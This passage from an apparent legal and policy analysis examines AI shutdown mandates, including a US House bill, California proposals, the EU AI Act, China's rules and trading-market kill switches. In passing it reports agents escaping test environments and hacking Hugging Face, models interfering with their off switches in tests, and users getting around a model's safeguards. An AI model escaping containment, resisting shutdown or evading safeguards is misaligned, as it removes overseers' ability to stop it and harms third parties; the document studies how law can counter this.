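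Companies also worry that audits could put their trade secrets at risk. The trade group NetChoice raised this objection to a bipartisan federal bill that proposed outside verifiers this year, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is fair for audits of training methods but much weaker for a shutdown drill, because the auditor needs to see that every copy stopped and does not need to know how the company trained the model.

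### Proof after an order

The House bill lets CISA choose how to verify that a company has obeyed an order, so the agency could rely on telemetry from the company. The bill also sets no deadline for the check. People outside the company would soon notice if a public chatbot were still answering, but not if a copy were still running in the company's research department.

A partial restriction is harder to verify than a complete stop. If Anthropic had tried in June to exclude only foreign nationals, it would have had to show that none of them, including its own employees, could reach the models by any route. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that internal tools and automated workflows might send requests to a restricted model without anyone choosing to. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues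 that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since officials track goods by serial number. Chatbot replies can't be tracked that way because they have no serial numbers. The mildest measures are the hardest to check, which creates some tension with the principle that officials should use the mildest sufficient one. A bill that favours mild measures should also require the access logs that would prove compliance.

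### What the fines would deter

The House bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations, such as lacking the shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. How much these fines deter a company depends on its size. The table compares them with daily revenue at annual revenues of $500 million (the bill's floor), $7.3 billion, and about $70 billion, which Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September as OpenAI's annual recurring revenue.

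| Annual revenue | Daily revenue | $2 million fine | $20 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1.5 times daily revenue | 15 times |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | A tenth | Equal to it |
| $70 billion | $192 million | About 1% | About a tenth |

A company with the lowest revenue the bill covers could owe a full year's revenue for defying an order for 25 days. A company of OpenAI's reported size that defied one for 18 days could take in about $3.5 billion in that time and owe at most $360 million. As a share of revenue, the fine therefore shrinks as companies grow, and it is lightest for those whose systems reach the most people.

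A company that obeys would lose less than the model's revenue, however, because it saves some computing costs while the model is off and customers may move to its other models, as they could in June when Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running. The $20 million fine exceeds the cost of obeying if the order would reduce the company's profit by less than $20 million a day. An order to suspend some accounts might well cost OpenAI less than that, but an order to stop its main model probably would not.

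A drafter could fix this by setting the maximum fine at $20 million or twice the company's daily revenue, whichever is greater. For OpenAI that would be about $384 million a day. Small companies might argue that even the existing fine is excessive under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids fines grossly disproportionate to the offence, but defying a genuine emergency order is a grave offence.

For the capability duty, the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose that keeping a reliable shutdown capability costs $200 million a year. A company that went without one for a year could owe at most $730 million, so a company concerned only with money would comply only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 27%. Without scheduled audits or drills, the chance could easily be lower.

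The bill also makes an exception for any "technical defect that results in a violation" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this covers a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency because of a software fault, so the company could repair the fault three weeks later and owe nothing. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a company can keep them from starting by never testing its mechanism. A better exception would exclude emergency orders and reward testing by covering only faults that a company finds in its own drills and then reports.

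Fines also arrive late, because the Secretary may impose one only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider good faith, previous violations and voluntary disclosure. The company might also claim a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud without a jury trial. The government would rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace-safety rules. A shutdown duty looks more like those rules than like fraud.

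A court order would be a stronger threat. The Secretary may refer a violation to the attorney general, who can ask a federal judge to order the company to comply. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when setting fines to force obedience, so a judge could fine the company more than $20 million a day. Executives who ignored the court could also go to jail. The bill would work better if it gave the judge a deadline of a day or two.

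### Stopping first and holding the hearing later

The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means a hearing first. Courts make an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let a city seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved something closer to a shutdown order. The Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The law specified what inspectors should look for and gave the government five days to answer an operator who asked for relief. The House bill also gives the Secretary five days, but it lacks the mining law's rule that an order to stop mining lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public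 hearing at or near the site.

A company would have a stronger objection to the bill's trigger. The emergency exception to the requirement of a prior hearing exists because delay is dangerous, but the bill lets the Secretary issue an order after determining only that an incident "has occurred", even if no danger remains. If the company had already fixed the fault, an order issued without a prior hearing would be hard to defend. The company could add that an unanswered petition counts as refused, so it might never learn why it lost. The government would answer that the company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and that the bill doesn't stop that court from suspending the order.

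In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private loss, the risk of a mistake and the public interest. A short order backed by evidence of continuing danger should survive that test, but an order that ran for months on the original finding alone might not.

### Does stopping a model restrict speech?

Supporters of a shutdown power can cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem with New York closing an adult bookshop over prostitution on the premises, because the law targeted the prostitution, not the books. By the same reasoning, the government may stop a model that is breaking into other people's computers even if the model also writes essays. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court went further and upheld a law that threatened a whole communications platform, because Congress had acted on national security grounds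 unrelated to what people said there.

Opponents would start with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close a "scandalous" newspaper as a nuisance. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information was commercial data about doctors' prescriptions. Users could claim a right to receive a model's answers whether or not the model has any rights. The law is unsettled, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

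The result will probably depend on the reason for the order. A shutdown ordered because an agent seized administrator accounts resembles *Arcara*. If the reason is that a model tells people how to exploit a software flaw, the order targets information, and a judge would examine it more strictly. The June action against Anthropic was closer to this second kind. Harvard Law Review recounts that Legion Legaltech, which sued over the action, argued that the model and its outputs were "informational materials", a category Congress has protected from sanctions law. The House bill's power over accounts is even more vulnerable to challenge, because a company's terms of service often restrict what users may write.

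### Compensation and vague wording

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. A temporary shutdown is unlikely to count as a taking, partly because the developer keeps its model's weights. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards.

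The developer's strongest precedent is *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which required compensation when a regulation made a landowner's property worthless. A frontier model loses its lead over rivals within months, so a shutdown order with no end date could destroy most of the model's value. But the Court remarked in *Lucas* that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that regulation might make their property worthless. An expiry date would strengthen the government's defense against both a takings claim and a due process claim.

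A law is also invalid if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids or for officials to apply it consistently. "High-stakes context" and "a goal that is not a goal intended" could both be challenged on this ground. The government can reply that a company is fined only for defying a specific order, so it knows exactly what it must do. The government can also cite *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court tolerated more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law.

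That reply works for orders but not for the duty to report an incident within 15 days, because the company receives no order and must decide for itself whether a model concealed an "intention". It risks $2 million a day if it decides wrongly. Vague wording also makes favouritism harder to prove. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Requiring written findings to be published would let a court compare cases.

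### California's order that stays in force

The California proposal would make a shutdown order effective immediately and keep it in force while a court reviews it. This is meant to prevent companies from delaying a shutdown by filing a lawsuit, which they could easily do for days if a challenge automatically suspended the order. The company would bear the losses from a mistaken order until a judge intervenes.

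The report offers several safeguards in return:

- officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control;
- they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat;
- they would rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed;
- the company could ask a court for a temporary injunction against the order;
- the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

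The state would also step in only when the company refuses or is unable to contain the problem itself. Together, these limits are tighter than those in the House bill, which has no evidence standard and no rule on ending an order.

The injunction is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a judge who has only a few hours to consider a technical dispute and an official warning of catastrophe will usually leave the order in place. The accounts of the report mention no deadline for the court and no compensation for a mistaken order. A bill could require a hearing within, say, three days, at which the state would have to prove its case again from the beginning. "Serious risk of loss of human control" also needs a definition, or it will draw the same complaint about vagueness as the House bill.

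### Servers and companies in other places

California can enforce a shutdown requirement against OpenAI and Anthropic more easily than most states could, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco and a company can be sued in the courts of its home state. Even if their servers are in Texas, California can order the people who control the servers to turn them off. A cloud provider with no presence in California would be harder to compel.

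The objection to a state shutdown requirement is that one state would be stopping a service for the whole world. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts infer from this some limits on what a single state may do. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork came from other states. It rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it controls business outside the state. But that ban covered sales in California, whereas a shutdown order could end the sale of a service run on a server in Texas to a customer in Ohio.

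California could issue a narrower order to stop serving people in the state. This order would be more likely to survive a legal challenge and might suit a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions. It would not stop an agent that is attacking a power company, because the attack doesn't depend on who can log in. A bill should therefore authorise both kinds of order and require officials to explain why they need the wider one. Neither kind would let California stop a model that a federal agency runs for itself, because a state may not regulate federal operations directly.

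Congress could override these state laws by statute, but so far it has not. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* describes the ban as "struck down", but no court ruled on it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In October 2026, lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore writing in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* still found no comprehensive federal AI law and a growing body of state legislation.

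The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this much. It expressly overrides state law only on public records, by exempting the information companies submit from both state and federal disclosure laws. A state could probably have its own shutdown mandate alongside the federal one. If the federal government lifted a shutdown order and California kept its own, the company could comply with both by keeping its system off, but it would argue that California was frustrating the federal decision. Congress should specify in the bill whether a state order can stand after the federal one is lifted.

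A shutdown requirement is harder to enforce against foreign developers. The House bill lets the Secretary investigate abroad, "consistent with applicable law", and does not limit its duties to American companies. But a fine has little effect on a company with no American assets, and a foreign government may forbid the company to cooperate. The practical targets are businesses in the United States. An American company that sells access to a Chinese model it runs could fall under the bill, but only if it earned $500 million a year from doing so.

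### What authorities can do without a new statute

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a tool of export law. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors to China. They are quick to issue, partly because few people have to agree. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

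It is legally unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House evidently thought existing law left a gap, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. A separate order on information technology from foreign adversaries targets imports, so it is poorly suited to use against an American model but might work against a foreign one.

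Criminal law covers some of the remaining cases. Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution helps against a criminal who directs an agent to break in, but it helps much less when an agent does so without anyone intending it.

### Why Fable 5 went offline in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, and by midnight both models were off for everyone.

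Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the American government required a restriction on foreign nationals, and that Anthropic extended it to everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official also confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. Kessler later defended the decision as based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* corrected the claim in Lieu and Moran's press release that Commerce had used export law to shut the models down.

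The two sides still disagree about whether the restriction was justified. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards to obtain something like a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same software vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others could repeat them.

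Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that this included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

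Anthropic had good reason to obey a letter it thought mistaken. A wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for each violation is about $300,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each foreign user counted as one violation, a thousand users would mean $300 million in penalties, and Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The House bill has no criminal penalties and caps civil penalties at a fixed daily amount, so for a large company it would be a weaker threat than the law the government already used.

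### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

States can also use general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Several attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

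The fixed penalties are tiny compared with revenue. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would come to $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue at the $70 billion annual rate. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a violation would raise the total to only $3.5 million.

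An injunction could matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) predicts that a successful suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its testing environments. A judge could in principle also require the company to keep a working means of shutdown, without a new statute. That order would bind only OpenAI, though, and Bonta filed the suit four months after the breach. If another breach occurred, he could ask for a temporary restraining order within days, but he would have to persuade a judge that a general law on nuisance or unfair competition justifies stopping a model.

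## Shutdown requirements that are already law

The European Union (EU) has enacted several shutdown mandates, while American legislators are debating them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it separate duties for stopping it, and lets regulators take a product off the market. Since January 2018, EU financial rules have also required firms that trade by computer to have a "kill functionality". Most of these rules cover systems built for a known purpose, which makes it easier to define what stopping them means.

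### The stop button in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs outside approval under those laws. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because it cost a lot to train. Newsom objected that SB 1047 lacked a similar focus on how systems are used.

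The human-oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* applies to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that staff at the deployer, the organisation using it, can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The rule does not specify when the system must be stopped and leaves that decision to the person overseeing it.

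The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what it requires will vary by system. For software that ranks job applicants, it may be enough to close the program and go back to reading applications by hand. Software that controls a city's water pumps has to leave them in a state that neither floods nor empties the system. Providers must have their systems assessed against these requirements before selling them, though for most Annex III systems they carry out the assessment themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such check before an emergency.

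The stop clause changed a little during drafting. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, it ended at "similar procedure". In June 2023 the European Parliament added the words about a safe state, along with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The final Act kept the safe state and left out the exception. This was sensible because almost any interruption harms performance, and a provider could have used the exception to avoid building a stop button. SB 1047 did not specify what state a shutdown should leave things in.

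### When a maker or user must stop

Two other articles require action when a problem appears. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider chooses which, so it may keep the system running if a quick correction is enough.

A breach of the Act triggers that duty. If a system presents a risk, Article 20 separately requires the provider to investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The article therefore does not clearly require a provider to disable a system it believes is dangerous but lawful. Article 82 partly fills this gap by letting a national authority demand action against a system that complies with the Act and still presents a risk.

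The deployer has the stricter duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A hospital that noticed its triage software missing heart attacks would have to stop using it, even if the manufacturer disagreed. None of the American bills gives customers a comparable duty, even though customers will often notice a fault first and know their own fallback best.

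### The postponement

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. According to its preamble, technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up authorities, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

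The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties together and left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, so the delay is not evidence that legislators objected to the stop button. A count of enacted shutdown mandates could easily mislead, however, because this one is already law but will bind nobody until December 2027.

Even then, many systems will be exempt. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. One unit on the market is enough to qualify, so a company that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without adding a stop procedure. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

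The Omnibus also stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The change may have little effect on whether machines can be shut down, since European machinery law already requires an emergency stop device on most of them.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

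A different part of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, covers general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

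A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine rises with turnover but not with each day of refusal. For a company with turnover of $70 billion, 3% is $2.1 billion. Fines under the House bill, at $20 million a day, would reach that amount after 105 days of defying an order.

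Article 93 also lets the Commission act on a warning, whereas the House bill requires an incident first. The Commission could have asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 without waiting for anyone to misuse it, although it would have had to argue that the request was necessary. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission may order interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.

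This is the closest thing in force to a power to issue emergency orders over frontier models, but it may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission based the regulation on clauses of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could argue that a power to block a product is more than a detailed arrangement, and that only the Parliament and Council could have created it. The Act also lists ignoring an Article 93 request as grounds for a fine, but doesn't list ignoring an interim measure. A legislature that wants an emergency power should put both the power and the penalty for defying it in the main statute.

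The July regulation is stronger on inspection. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and anything the provider's employees can reach. It can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months, which addresses the problem of auditors depending on the companies they audit.

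All of these powers concern the European market, so a provider could withdraw a model by blocking European customers while continuing to run it for everyone else and inside its own laboratories. Article 93 does not require the provider to build a way to stop inference. If the weights are already public, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems built on the provider's own model, including the leading chatbots. The office can order a provider to correct a breach and impose penalties for each day it refuses, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with annual turnover of $70 billion, the maximum would be about $9.6 million a day if the limit refers to daily turnover. The office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that a breach occurred, so the procedure is better suited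 to a company that refuses to comply than to an emergency that requires fast action.

### What the Commission has used so far

GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* describes the Commission's requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models as the first use of its enforcement powers. In October the AI Office sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty.

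Formal proceedings could start before the end of the year or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". No one has reported a request to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a request would be a much larger step politically, because President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

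The inquiry raises the same question about testing as the House bill. Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin noted in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

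That reading is sensible, and Congress could close the gap in the House bill by copying it. But the Act's research exemption does not state it explicitly, so a court may have to decide. The Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during development. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. Either argument could support a fine or a demand for better safeguards. But withdrawal would still be of little use against the prototype in OpenAI's breach, because the company had never put it on the market.

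### China's rule on generative AI services

Seven Chinese government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures have applied since 15 August of that year. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act promptly, for example by no longer generating or transmitting it, and to report the matter. If a user breaks the law through the service, the provider must take steps such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending their access. Under Article 21, authorities can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

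The Measures therefore require providers to stop particular outputs and let authorities order the whole service suspended. They do not require a provider to show in advance that it can shut its model down. The trigger is illegality, which in China includes a wide range of political speech, so the Measures are poorly suited to a loss of control that produces no illegal content. They also exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so, like the EU's market powers, they have little bearing on an unreleased prototype.

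### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu. CNBC reported in its headline that the pledges included a "kill switch".

The text contains no kill switch. Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company could keep this promise and still have no way to quickly stop a model that was already running. The commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and no authority can punish a breach.

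Four more companies signed later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The evaluator METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty signatories by December 2025. Companies can also change their published policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when holding back would put it at the greatest disadvantage. The commitments have no force as a shutdown mandate, but they did lead many developers to write down their thresholds, and legislators could later require by law what companies had already agreed to do.

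### Kill functionality in automated trading

Trading firms use algorithms that can send thousands of orders a second, so a fault can become very expensive before anyone understands it. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires these firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one source without stopping the others.

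The regulation also requires compliance staff to have direct access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Alerts from real-time monitoring must arrive within five seconds of the event. Once a strategy has executed a preset number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A companion regulation lets exchanges cancel a member's orders themselves, so they don't have to rely on the firm to stop its own trading.

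The American equivalent, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, does not require a kill switch. Adopted in 2010, it requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these systems, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule is meant to stop bad orders before they reach the market, whereas the European kill functionality deals with orders already there.

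An error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 shows how the two kinds of control work together. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that sold in portions and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. Cancelling prevented nearly all of the remaining sales but could not reverse those already made.

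### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure in automated trading happened while Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. Knight Capital, a large American broker, used a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's October 2013 order, Knight installed new code in late July 2012 for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a software flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

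When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. A 2005 change had disconnected the code that detected when an order was complete, so the program kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million and needed a $400 million rescue within days.

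That is an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The actual loss could have been higher or lower, since it depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and its capital limits could not automatically block orders. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router if it behaved abnormally.

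Without such a procedure, staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses. A firm with a practised shutdown procedure could have stopped trading first and then looked for the cause.

The European duty to cancel unexecuted orders would not have been enough on its own, because Knight's orders were turning into trades almost at once and the firm needed a way to stop sending new ones. The European rule requiring a system to be disabled after a set number of executions comes closer to meeting that need.

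Knight also bore most of the loss itself, and that loss was nearly forty times the $12 million penalty it paid the SEC. Even with that much to lose, the firm had not prepared a way to stop, which weakens the argument that companies will build shutdown capabilities out of self-interest.

### How far the comparison carries

The table compares the rules by who acts, on what trigger and from what date.

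| Rule | Who must act | What triggers it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider builds the stop procedure and the deployer's staff use it | The overseer's judgement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Reason to think use may present a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
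| AI Act, Article 93 | The provider, at the Commission's request | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | August 2026 |
| EU trading rule | The trading firm | An emergency, as the firm judges it | January 2018 |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker | An order that exceeds a limit or looks erroneous | July 2011 for most of the rule |
| China's 2023 Measures | The provider, or authorities ordering a suspension | Illegal content or use, or a serious or uncorrected violation | August 2023 |

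Trading firms can comply with a stopping rule because the system is bounded, its operator is known, and the law names the action required. An order router connects to a known list of exchanges, and the firm running it has a licence and a supervisor. To stop, the firm cancels its orders and sends no more.

A closed frontier model is comparable in two respects. It also has an identified operator, and SB 1047 specified the required action by defining a full shutdown. The comparison fails for open-weight models, which may have thousands of operators.

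AI agents are harder to shut down than trading algorithms because their actions do not all pass through one place. Every order from a trading algorithm goes to an exchange, which records it and can cancel it. An agent with open internet access can create accounts and leave programs on other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. No exchange records those actions, and there is no general way to cancel them. Some AI models have also interfered with their off switches in tests, which trading algorithms have no tendency to do.

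"Safe state" is also difficult to define for a model with many uses. The operator of a water system knows what its pumps should do when the software stops, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know this for every customer, so it cannot build one stop procedure that is safe for all of them. The AI Act deals with this by requiring deployers themselves to suspend use. Frontier-model bills place almost all of the duty on the developer, and would work better if customers that run critical systems had to define their own safe state.

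Drafters could still copy much of the trading rule for agents that act only through tools the developer provides. A bill could require the developer to route every payment, login and command through a gateway that records which agent sent it and can cancel anything still pending. It could also require the gateway to cut off an agent after a set number of unusual actions until a named employee restores access. Developers would lose some speed, and agents confined to the gateway would be less useful. If an agent were allowed to act outside the gateway, the developer could promise to stop the model but not everything the model had started.

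## When the next bill leaves the shutdown duty out: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Neither bill ever contained that requirement, but for part of the summer of 2025, SB 53 had a weaker clause that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut their models down.

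### What Newsom's experts recommended

At the time of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise on guardrails for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's conclusions. It came out in draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June.

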